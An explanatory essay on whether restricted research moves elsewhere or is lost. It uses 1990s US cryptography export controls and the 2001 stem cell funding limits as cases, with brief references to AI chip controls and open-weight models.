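# Cryptography export controls and stem cell funding limits as cases of displaced research

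## What is displaced research, and how can it be told apart from lost research?

A common argument against restricting a field of research is that the restriction only moves the work elsewhere. Displaced research is work that a restriction shifts to another place, other people, other funding or another form. Lost research is work that, because of the restriction, nobody does. Most restrictions probably cause some of both, and the strength of the argument depends on the proportion.

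Two American cases are often cited as proof that restricted research moves elsewhere. In the 1990s the United States required a government licence to export strong encryption. The usual account is that programmers abroad and open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and change, took over the work. From August 2001 the federal government paid for research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from stocks that already existed, and the research is usually said to have moved to other countries and to US states with their own funding. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) conclude from the stem cell case that attempts to steer science in one area may drive it to places with fewer restrictions or more support. If this conclusion holds, it also matters for artificial intelligence, where the United States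 has restricted exports of the most powerful chips since October 2022.

### Encryption, stem cells and AI models

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 65,000 times as many. Strong encryption uses keys long enough that the computers of the day can't try every possibility. The "export-grade" encryption that US firms sold abroad in the 1990s typically used keys of only 40 bits.

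A stem cell is an unspecialised cell that can renew itself and can also turn into, say, a heart cell or a skin cell. Embryonic stem cells come from an early embryo and can become any of the more than 200 cell types in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998 (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012, *Growing Stem Cells*). Scientists work with cell lines, which are populations of cells that descend from one source and keep growing in the laboratory. Under the 2001 policy, funding for research on a line depended on the line's age.

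A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. According to the index that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to rank models, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The comparison includes models from December 2025. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. According to eWeek's *China’s ‘AI Tigers’ Pounce*, American firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic largely keep their weights private, while many of their Chinese competitors publish theirs.

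### Where restricted work can go

Research can move to another place, as when a laboratory in Israel or Singapore takes up experiments that an American laboratory drops. It can also stay in the same building but change funders. The 2001 stem cell policy did not restrict state or private money, and Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Work can also be released in a different form. For example, code that a company may not sell abroad can appear on the internet as open-source software.

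Finally, scientists can change their method. According to Furman and colleagues, animal cells and adult stem cells were natural alternatives for scientists who had few ways to fund work on human embryonic stem cells. A paper on mouse cells differs from the paper on human cells that its author would otherwise have written, so whether the research counts as displaced or lost depends on its purpose. A scientist looking for a diabetes treatment may find one with either kind of cell, but one studying how human embryos develop loses something by switching.

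Criminologists use a similar list when they study whether policing one street moves crime to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists shifts in time, place, target, tactic and type of offence. It applies the term only to offenders who adapt, so when a new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner, it calls this "replacement". Excluding replacement from a definition of displaced research would defeat the purpose, because someone who wants to know whether a discovery will happen has little reason to care which scientist makes it.

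The criminologists' list also counts a change of time as displacement. For research, it seems better to treat delay separately, because a result that arrives three years late has not moved elsewhere, and nobody has it in the meantime. Lost research is a third category, made up of work that nobody ever does, such as a cell line that no laboratory made or a project that a student would have pursued had they not chosen another field. It is very hard to observe because it leaves almost no trace. Displaced research leaves papers, grants and code, so someone who looks casually at the record will tend to find displacement rather than loss.

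### The leakage rate

Climate policy has a measure for the proportion. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. An International Energy Agency definition, which CEESE's *Carbon leakage* quotes, adds an important condition: both changes must result from the policy. Carried over to research, this gives

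leakage rate = work gained elsewhere because of the restriction ÷ work lost where the restriction applies.

Suppose a country would produce 100 papers in some field without a restriction, and all other countries together would produce 50. With the restriction, it produces 70 and the others produce 62. The restricted country loses 30 papers and the others gain 12, so the leakage rate is 12/30, or 40%. No country produces the remaining 18 papers.

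The leakage rate depends on what counts as "elsewhere". Suppose federal money would have paid for 60 of the country's 100 papers and now pays for 20, while state and private money pays for 50 instead of 40. The country now produces 70 papers, a loss of 30, and 12 more are produced abroad, so the national leakage rate is 40%. For the federal programme alone, the loss is 40 papers and the gain elsewhere is 22 (10 at home with other money and 12 abroad), a leakage rate of 55%. The world loses 18 papers on either count. Two people can therefore quote different leakage rates for the same events without disagreeing about any fact, so a rate is of little use unless it is clear what counts as "elsewhere".

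A rate above 100% is possible in principle, and would mean that the restriction increased the total, perhaps because other countries saw an opening and invested more than the restricted country had given up. One climate model in the IPCC's review gives 25% to 130%, depending on its assumptions about competition between heavy industries, and an earlier one gives 10.5%. These are modelled rates, not observed ones, and the panel doubted the high ones, partly because governments tend to exempt the industries most likely to leave.

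Measurements from other fields do not provide a default value either. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* studied the tax credits that US states use to attract corporate research and development. In its data for 1981 to 2004, a 1% fall in a state's cost of research raised research there by about 2.5% in the long run, and a 1% fall in other states' costs lowered it by about as much. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from other states, although this is a central estimate with a wide margin of error. This is about as mobile as research gets, because companies were moving budgets between states of one country in response to a subsidy, not a ban.

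Research on crime, though not direct evidence about scientists, counts against the idea that blocked activity automatically moves elsewhere. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports a review of 102 evaluations that looked for displacement a total of 572 times and found it 26% of the time. Where crime did move to another area, the increase there was usually smaller than the reduction in the original one. The Center adds that some displacement escapes detection, for instance when offenders go to a jurisdiction that supplies no data. Anyone counting research in foreign or secret programmes will face the same problem.

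### Why shares mislead

Many claims about displaced research rest on national shares, because shares are easy to obtain. In the example above, the restricted country's share of the world's papers falls from 67% (100 of 150) to 53% (70 of 132). This fall does not by itself show displacement, because several quite different changes in output at home and abroad could produce the same 53%.

| What happened | Restricted country | Other countries | World total | Restricted country's share | Leakage rate |
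|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 50 | 150 | 67% | – |
| Restriction; some of the lost work moves | 70 | 62 | 132 | 53% | 40% |
| Restriction; all of the lost work moves | 80 | 70 | 150 | 53% | 100% |
| Restriction; none of the lost work moves | 56 | 50 | 106 | 53% | 0% |
| Restriction has no effect; others grow anyway | 100 | 89 | 189 | 53% | undefined |

In the bottom row, the restricted country publishes exactly what it would have published without the restriction, but its share falls because other countries have expanded their research for unrelated reasons. This is a realistic worry for the years after 2001, when China and other countries were investing more in science generally. A falling share alone doesn't show whether a restriction moved all the affected work abroad, destroyed much of it, or had no effect. A steady share doesn't prove that a restriction was harmless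 either, because the country's share might have risen without it.

### What would have happened otherwise

Absolute numbers are better than shares, but they need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the restriction. Comparing the years before and after the rule is not enough, because it counts growth elsewhere that would have happened anyway as an effect of the rule and leaves out growth at home that the rule prevented. Suppose that in the year before the rule, the restricted country in the example had published 80 papers and the others 40, in a field that was growing quickly everywhere. Comparing before and after would show a fall of 10 papers at home and a rise of 22 elsewhere, which gives a leakage rate of 220%, although the true rate is still 40%.

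Other events can also coincide with a restriction. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how the American chip controls of October 2022 came one month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and how Chinese developers had to respond to both. The controls may have influenced what they built afterwards, but we can't tell how much from the order of events.

One way to estimate what would have happened without a restriction is to compare the restricted field with another field. Furman and colleagues require that the policy did not affect the comparison field, that the two fields looked similar before the policy, and that there is good reason to think the restricted field would otherwise have followed the same path afterwards. For human embryonic stem cells, they chose RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, the two had spread abroad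 at similar rates until 2001, and biologists considered them about equally important. If the American position weakened in stem cells but held up in RNA interference, a general globalisation of science could not easily explain the difference.

Furman and colleagues chose RNA interference as their main comparison over other stem cell research, which seems the more obvious choice, because scientists could switch into other stem cell work. If the policy pushed scientists from human embryonic cells to mouse cells, then research on mouse cells was partly a result of the policy and could not show what would have happened without it. RNA interference used different materials and techniques, and laboratories did not move back and forth between the two fields. A good comparison field is therefore similar enough to share the same trends but too different for displaced researchers to move into, and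 such a field may not always exist.

Even with a good comparison field, using other countries as the baseline can misstate a policy's effect. The standard technique, difference-in-differences, takes the change in the group under the policy, subtracts the change in a group outside it, and treats the remainder as the policy's effect. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, shows that the result is biased when the policy also affects the outside group. In the worked example, the restricted country is down 30 papers and the others are up 12, relative to the paths they would have followed. Subtracting one from the other gives a fall of 42, although the country lost only 30, and this overstatement grows as more work moves abroad.

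Butts proposes to correct for this by separating out the places close enough to be affected by the policy. This works if the policy's effects fade with distance, as they usually do for a hospital or a factory. It is much less clear that they do for research, because a group on another continent can use a published result as easily as one across the street.

In the best-known estimate from the stem cell case, Furman and colleagues find that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. They compare it with output in the rest of the world, using RNA interference research to correct for general trends. The estimate is evidence that the policy changed the American position, but calculating a leakage rate from it would require a separate estimate of how much other countries gained because of the policy.

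### Total, timing and care

A restriction may change how much work people do in total, when they do it, and how carefully they do it. Each of these can change without the others.

The leakage rate describes the total, but the result depends on when one counts. If the 30 missing papers in the example all appear five years later, a count in the second year will show a serious loss and a count after ten years will show none. A similar effect may explain an apparent conflict in the stem cell literature. Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on the overall volume of American research on these cells between 2001 and 2010, while Furman and colleagues found a large shortfall, concentrated in 2001 to 2003. Both could be right about their own question if the policy mainly delayed research. How much a delay matters depends on the purpose of the rule. It is a loss to a patient waiting for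 a treatment, but it may be exactly what a government wants if it needs time to prepare for a dangerous technology.

Care means the precautions taken by whoever ends up doing the work: how they test it, whom they let use it, and whether anyone supervises them. Counts of papers or products don't measure it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes "benign" displacement, where the relocated crime does less harm than before, from "malign" displacement, where it does more, and the same distinction applies to research. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 finds that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models in particular. A restriction that moved AI work from closed models to open-weight ones could therefore leave less control over misuse even if it reduced the total amount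 of work. Work could also move to people who are more careful than those who gave it up. Because care can differ in this way, a 20% leakage rate to careless people may do more damage than an 80% rate to careful people.

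## What did the US cryptography export rules forbid, and how did they end?

Throughout the 1990s, Americans could write, sell, import and use encryption of any strength inside the United States, but they needed the government's permission to send it abroad. Until the end of 1996, the law treated most encryption software as a weapon. The rules were aimed mainly at products, but they also restricted some researchers, because cryptographers often publish their ideas as working code and foreigners can download code posted on the internet.

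### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The most advanced techniques were secret and used mainly by soldiers, diplomats and spies. Export law treated cryptography as military technology. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President decides which items count as "defense articles" and puts them on the US Munitions List. Exporting a listed item requires the State Department's approval. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a report requested by Congress, quotes the department's regulations, which covered any cryptographic equipment or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

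To get a licence, a company had to register with the government as an arms exporter and apply to supply a particular foreign customer for stated uses. Its contract had to bind the customer to those uses. The NSA advised on the application, and the State Department could take as long as it needed and refuse on broad grounds of national interest. It did not have to consider whether the customer could already buy an equivalent product from a non-US company (foreign availability). Courts could not review the decision to class a product as a munition, according to *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Products with both civilian and military uses normally went on the Commerce Department's more lenient list, where officials had 120 days to decide and the law required them to consider foreign availability.

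The rules covered technical data as well as products, and telling a foreigner about controlled technology counted as an export even inside the United States. A professor could therefore, in theory, need a licence to teach a class about such technology if it included foreign students. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had an interface for adding it.

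In practice, academic cryptographers had more freedom than the export rules suggest. In the late 1970s an NSA employee warned a professional body that a talk by Stanford researchers on public-key cryptography might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers, and the talk went ahead. From 1980 cryptographers could submit papers to the NSA for voluntary review before publication. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the agency asked for few changes and finds no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

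### The 40-bit and 56-bit limits

Before 1983, every export of cryptography needed its own licence. The State Department then loosened the rules in steps. The most important step for ordinary software was a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group. It allowed mass-market programs to move to the Commerce Department's list if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. The program also had to prevent users from altering the encryption, and the vendor had to encrypt test data to show that it had implemented the cipher as approved. The National Research Council could find no analytical basis for the number 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

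Banks got much better terms. Products designed only for banking or money transactions could use keys of any length, because national security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. Banks and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies could also usually get licences to use strong encryption internally, though the practice was informal and approval was not guaranteed.

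The 40-bit limit soon looked inadequate. In 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an MIT student did it in the same time with one $83,000 graphics computer. A year later it took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a second briefing from 2001.

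The next limit, 56 bits, was the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data and businesses used widely. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, which the company shortened after discussions with the NSA. The shorter key weakened the cipher considerably, although some of the NSA's other suggestions seem to have strengthened it.

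In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to "key recovery". A product with key recovery leaves a spare key with a third party, who must give it to police who have legal authority. The government granted licences for six months at a time so it could check each company's progress. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

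| Rules of | Longest key for general export without key recovery | Notable exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Any length for banking transactions |
| December 1996 | 56 bits, if the exporter was developing key recovery | Any length with key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits | Any length for US companies' subsidiaries, insurers, health care and some online merchants |
| January 2000 | Any length | Licence needed for non-retail sales to governments; seven countries excluded |

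The 16 extra bits did not protect DES for long. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that it could find a 56-bit key with less than $250,000 of equipment. The Congressional Research Service reports that the search took 22 hours and 15 minutes on a network of nearly 100,000 PCs, but these details seem to belong to a later attack that combined the foundation's purpose-built machine with such a network. That time is still a useful benchmark for the other key lengths.

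| Key length | Possible keys | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 22 hours 15 minutes |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 8 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 12 billion billion years |

The foundation's machine tried one key after another, so the only flaw it exposed in DES was the short key. It proved that a small private organisation could afford an attack that people had associated with intelligence agencies. It made no practical difference to the security of 128-bit keys. Two months later, the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery. By then the software industry was arguing that 56 bits was not enough.

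### The government's case for control

The National Research Council concluded, partly from talks with senior officials, that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read intercepted messages would decline in the long run. If the goal was delay, the fact that some strong products were already available abroad does not show that the policy had failed.

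The intelligence concern was serious. A State Department official told the court in the Bernstein case, discussed below, that the spread of encryption products would help foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications. Supporters of the controls argued that they would help the police even if sophisticated criminals could write their own encryption. Criminals have to deal with banks and airlines, and if those companies used products with key recovery, the police could read at least that part of the traffic. Supporters also pointed out that criminals had kept using telephones for decades after the police began tapping them, because the phone network was cheap and convenient. The argument seems reasonable, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software.

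The controls also served a domestic purpose. The FBI wanted to read suspects' messages at home, but the administration doubted that it could get restrictions on domestic use accepted. Limits on exports also influenced what companies sold at home, because most did not want the expense of making separate versions for Americans and foreigners. In September 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, went further and told a Senate committee that products made in or imported into the United States should have to include key recovery. A House committee approved a similar amendment, but Gore said that Freeh's view was not a change in the administration's policy, and Congress never enacted the requirement.

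### Clipper and key escrow

Key recovery grew out of an earlier plan, the Clipper chip. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES, and officials worried that a mass market for such devices would defeat lawful wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed the chip as an alternative. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both parts and listen in.

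Almost all the written comments the government received opposed the plan. The government adopted Clipper anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone. Other companies objected mainly to the government holding the keys. In response, the administration proposed that private "trusted third parties" hold them instead, and in 1995 it offered to relax export controls on 64-bit encryption software if the keys were in escrow. By 1996 it was calling the idea "key recovery" and presenting it as a service to customers who lost their keys.

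Key recovery had a real market, at least for stored data, since a business that loses its key loses its files. It is much less clear why anyone would want a spare key to a telephone call that has ended. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists also warned that key recovery would create a new way to break into data and would be expensive to run on a large scale. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, nevertheless formed an alliance in October 1996 to develop it. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, doubt that all of them intended to do so, since members received immediate export concessions.

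### PGP and the printed page

The best-known test of the rules outside the courts was Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann. He hurried its development partly because Joe Biden, then a senator, had put into a bill the view that the government should be able to obtain the plain text of messages. Zimmermann said he would share the program only with fellow Americans, but copies quickly spread around the world.

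US Customs opened a formal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993, two months before the Clipper announcement. Jarvis and Martin think officials may have encouraged it to clear the way for key escrow, but they have no direct evidence. If prosecutors could show that putting a program online counted as exporting it, the government would gain considerable power over domestic distribution. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996 without charges or an explanation, so no court ruled on the question in Zimmermann's case.

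The government let people export books containing encryption code but not disks containing the same code. Philip Karn, an engineer, tested this with *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The State Department allowed the export of the book but not of a diskette containing its source code, the human-readable text of a program. Karn sued and lost in March 1996. The judge accepted the government's argument that foreigners could use code on a disk more easily, and he declined to second-guess the government's foreign policy.

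PGP eventually went abroad in printed form. In March 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, announced that a Swiss firm had developed a 128-bit version from one of his books. Network Associates had given the Swiss developers no technical help and believed it had broken no law. Opponents presented this as proof that the controls were futile.

### What the courts held in Bernstein

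Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption system. A hash function reduces any input to a short fingerprint, and people could export one freely. He thought it absurd to control encryption but not the component from which anyone could build it, and wrote Snuffle partly to make that point. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his paper, his source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said the paper had not needed a licence.

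Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. By then the government was moving regulation of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. Patel struck those down in August 1997 but suspended her order while the government appealed.

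The appeal produced the most famous decision in the case, the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). By two votes to one, the judges held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The fact that code can also make a computer do something did not remove its protection. They then found three faults with the licensing system:

- Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion.
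- The 90-day deadline for a decision no longer applied once officials referred an application to the President, and internal appeals had no fixed deadline.
- A disappointed applicant could not go to court.

The judges objected to how the government licensed speech, but they did not establish a right to export encryption. They left open whether a licensing system with clear criteria, deadlines and court review would be lawful. They expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. The dissenting judge argued that most people use source code to protect their messages, not to express ideas. According to the legal site Internet Library, one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

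On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew its May ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999). The government changed its regulations before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the case went back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer said that it would not enforce several parts of them, as Bernstein reported in cr.yp.to's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003). Patel dismissed the case in 2003 for lack of standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes her as saying that he could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement".

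Bernstein therefore won repeatedly against the old rules but left no binding appeal ruling against them. Peter Junger, the law professor who brought *Junger v. Daley*, pointed out in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his own case produced the leading appeal decision on code as speech. The Sixth Circuit held there in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and it acknowledged that national security might sometimes outweigh the protection.

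### The rules of 1996 and 2000

Commercial encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control at the end of 1996, but the President attached special conditions that limited the effect of the change. The Justice Department gained a vote on export policy, and the Commerce Department was exempted from its usual duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad. The new regulations also explicitly defined putting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep foreigners from getting it.

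The main liberalisation came with the rules of 14 January 2000, which the administration had outlined the previous September. After a technical review, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length without a licence to all but seven countries, which the United States listed as supporters of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

Export restrictions no longer applied to published source code if anyone could obtain it and its author charged no royalty for its use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Industry and privacy groups had criticised an earlier draft for lacking this provision. Authors still had to notify the government if they posted code online, but not if they printed it. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could put his code on his website.

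Companies still needed a licence to sell non-retail products to most foreign governments, and they had to submit products for review and report many of their exports. In October 2000 the government dropped the distinction between government and private customers for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. Encryption stayed on the Commerce Department's list, and because Congress had passed no law to protect the reforms, a later administration could reverse them by regulation.

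### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, lobbyists and activists, and concluded that industry pressure was probably decisive in ending key escrow. Microsoft and the encryption company RSA Data Security led a campaign arguing that foreigners would not buy products if the US government could get the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". Only one interviewee, a former technical director at the NSA, saw little influence from industry.

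This evidence is good but limited. The interviews took place in 2021, more than twenty years after the events, and about four in five of the people the researchers approached did not take part. The study also explains why key escrow lost support in late 1997, not why the government freed nearly all retail encryption in 2000. The same pressure plausibly contributed to the later decision, but that decision may also have had other causes.

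Litigation is the most obvious explanation for the end of the controls. McConnell recalled that the policy papers sent to senior officials never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow, while the NSA's former technical director called the rulings the main driver. The timing fits the 2000 rules better. The administration announced its new policy four months after losing the Bernstein appeal, and the final version freed the kind of publication at issue in the case. Litigation probably influenced the exemption for source code more than the freedom to sell commercial products, which the Ninth Circuit had barely discussed.

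Congress influenced the rules mainly through the threat of legislation. A House bill to relax the controls had 258 co-sponsors in 1999, but five committees produced conflicting versions, two of which would have allowed strict controls, and none became law.

Europe's role is clearer in the failure of key escrow than in the end of export controls. The plan needed other countries to join, since a criminal could otherwise buy a foreign product without a spare key. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. But many European countries also supported some export controls. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group that includes the United States and many European countries, agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption above 64 bits, which their earlier rules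 had left unrestricted.

The availability of foreign encryption products had little formal role, because neither the State Department's rules nor the special Commerce Department rules of 1996 required officials to consider it. Its influence was political. Industry groups circulated surveys that counted hundreds of foreign encryption products, and by late 1997, McConnell recalled, the general feeling in government was that it was too late to hold American companies back. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, said that nobody had looked very closely at the claim that foreigners would reject American products with key escrow. The prospect of losing a market could persuade officials even if they did not know how much of it was already lost, so the reversal is weak evidence that the work itself had moved abroad.

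## Did cryptographic work move abroad and into open-source code?

Some cryptographic work did move abroad. In the late 1990s American companies turned to programmers in Australia and Russia for encryption they could not export from the United States, and foreign companies built products to fill gaps created by the US rules. But much of the foreign work that critics of the controls pointed to would probably have happened anyway, and nobody measured how much. Open-source code did little to help Americans avoid the controls, because until 2000 the rules restricted free code on the internet as well as commercial software. Most of the people who could freely publish strong encryption were outside the United States.

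### The 1999 survey

The best-known evidence comes from June 1999, when the controls were still in force. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 hardware and software products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104, and then Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. The paper also listed 512 foreign companies in at least 67 countries, but these included distributors, so the country count overstates how many places were developing encryption.

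The team, from George Washington University and the software company Network Associates, updated the foreign part of a database of encryption products that the security firm Trusted Information Systems had kept since April 1993. They posted a call for information on newsgroups and mailing lists, looked through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which produced most of the new entries. In three weeks they added 149 products, an increase of 23% since December 1997. They describe these as new to the market, but some may have been new only to the researchers. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because they discovered five products from a company that had started in 1996.

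Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP and wanted to sell it abroad. Both organisations stood to benefit from a long list, though this doesn't make the count wrong.

How many of the 805 products could replace what American companies were forbidden to export? Hoffman and colleagues identified at least 167, or 21%, that used a cipher designed for longer keys than the 56 bits of DES:

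- 123 used Triple DES, which applies DES repeatedly with two or three keys, for an effective length of 112 or 168 bits.
- 54 used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key.
- 36 used Blowfish, 12 used the Canadian cipher CAST-128, and 2 used RC5.

Some products offered more than one of these ciphers. A cipher's name alone doesn't show how strong a product is, because several of the ciphers accept keys of different lengths. Blowfish accepts keys from 32 to 448 bits, and the Israeli company Check Point sold CAST with both 40-bit and 128-bit keys.

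Many of the remaining products used DES, which has a 56-bit key. *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* (Wolfe 1998), a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that DES accounted for 281 of the 656 foreign products in the December 1997 database. By the time of the 1999 survey, American companies could export 56-bit products too. So although 805 is a fair minimum for the number of foreign encryption products, it greatly exceeds the number of known alternatives to what the rules still restricted.

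Hoffman and colleagues concluded that foreign and American products were of comparable quality on average, with good and bad examples of both. They give no test results, although Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years.

Many foreign companies used the American export rules as a selling point. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and no back doors. JCP, in Britain, called exported American tools "crippled". Data Fellows, in Finland, pointed out that it had developed its technology in Europe and could sell it anywhere encryption was legal. RPK kept its research in New Zealand, Switzerland and Britain, and ran its sales and marketing from San Francisco. These advertisements show what the companies thought would persuade customers, but they are much weaker evidence of why the companies had gone into business.

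### The counts before and after

Trusted Information Systems had found about 450 foreign encryption products when it briefed the National Research Council in the mid-1990s, and 656 by the end of 1997. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, sixteen years after the United States stopped restricting most encryption exports.

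| | December 1997 | May 1999 | February 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products from outside the US | 656 | 805 | 546 |
| US products | 963 | not updated | 304 |
| Countries outside the US with a product | 29 | 35 | 54 |
| British products | 119 | 139 | 54 |
| German products | 76 | 104 | 112 |

The 2016 researchers asked readers of Schneier's security blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched app stores, code repositories and existing lists. They could not assign a country to about 15 of their 865 products. The number of suppliers is also uncertain. The survey lists 587, of which 374 were foreign, while *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016), the blog post announcing it, gives 619, of which 412 were foreign. All these totals are minimums. Very few products from the 1999 list reappeared in 2016.

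Of the products with a known country, 41% were foreign in 1997 and 64% in 2016. If the export controls had been the main reason for the foreign share, one might expect it to have fallen after 2000. The increase is weak evidence against that explanation, however, because the two counts used different methods and the whole software market changed in between.

The 1999 survey could not have shown that the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, although Schneier and colleagues also claim it showed this. It listed only products that existed, so it left out products that the controls had kept anyone from making, including strong versions of the American software that most people used.

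### Which projects moved?

Individual projects are more informative than the totals, because their histories sometimes reveal why people worked where they did.

| Project | What it was | Who wrote it, and where | What the US rules seem to have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE SSL-C | Toolkit for secure web connections | RSA's Australian branch | Where an American company employed people |
| SunScreen SKIP E+ | Network encryption | Elvis+, Russia, for Sun | Which supplier an American company used |
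| Stronghold | Web server | C2Net, in Europe and Australia | Probably where an American company did the work |
| Twister | Internet banking software | Brokat, Germany | Whether there was a market |
| Cryptozilla | Netscape's browser with encryption restored | Nine Australians and three Britons | Whether the work was needed |
| GnuPG | Free replacement for PGP | Werner Koch, Germany | Who wrote it |
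| SSLeay | Free library for secure web connections | Eric Young and Tim Hudson, Australia | Unclear |
| OpenSSL | Successor to SSLeay | A group of Europeans | Little directly |
| SSH | Secure remote login | Tatu Ylönen, Finland | How its makers advertised it |
| OpenBSD | Free operating system | A project led from Canada | Where it did its encryption work |
| International PGP | PGP for users abroad | Americans, then volunteers led from Norway | How the code left the country |
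| Debian's "non-US" archive | Store of free software | Debian volunteers | Where the files were |

### American companies abroad

RSA Data Security is the clearest case of an American company moving work abroad because of the export rules. In December 1998 it hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written SSLeay, a free implementation of the SSL protocol that protected web connections. In January 1999 it opened a development centre in Brisbane built around them. RSA presented the branch's first product as a way for US firms to offer strong encryption worldwide, in an announcement that John Young (1999) reposted in *RSA Gets SSLeay, Eric, Tim*. According to a *Wired* report excerpted by Linux Today, RSA opened the branch both to get around the export restrictions and to secure the two programmers.

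But RSA based its product on code that Young had begun in 1995 and did not send an American team to Brisbane, so much of the work had been Australian all along. The restriction sent American money to Australia, where it added whatever work Young and Hudson did for RSA that they would not otherwise have done.

The computer company Sun Microsystems similarly announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Russian company that had worked from a protocol Sun had already published. C2Net, a Californian company, had its Stronghold web server developed in Europe and Australia. According to Inf's Lair (2017), a personal blog, Stronghold was the only commercial web server that offered strong encryption everywhere. Young and Hudson were working for C2Net in 1998, before RSA hired them.

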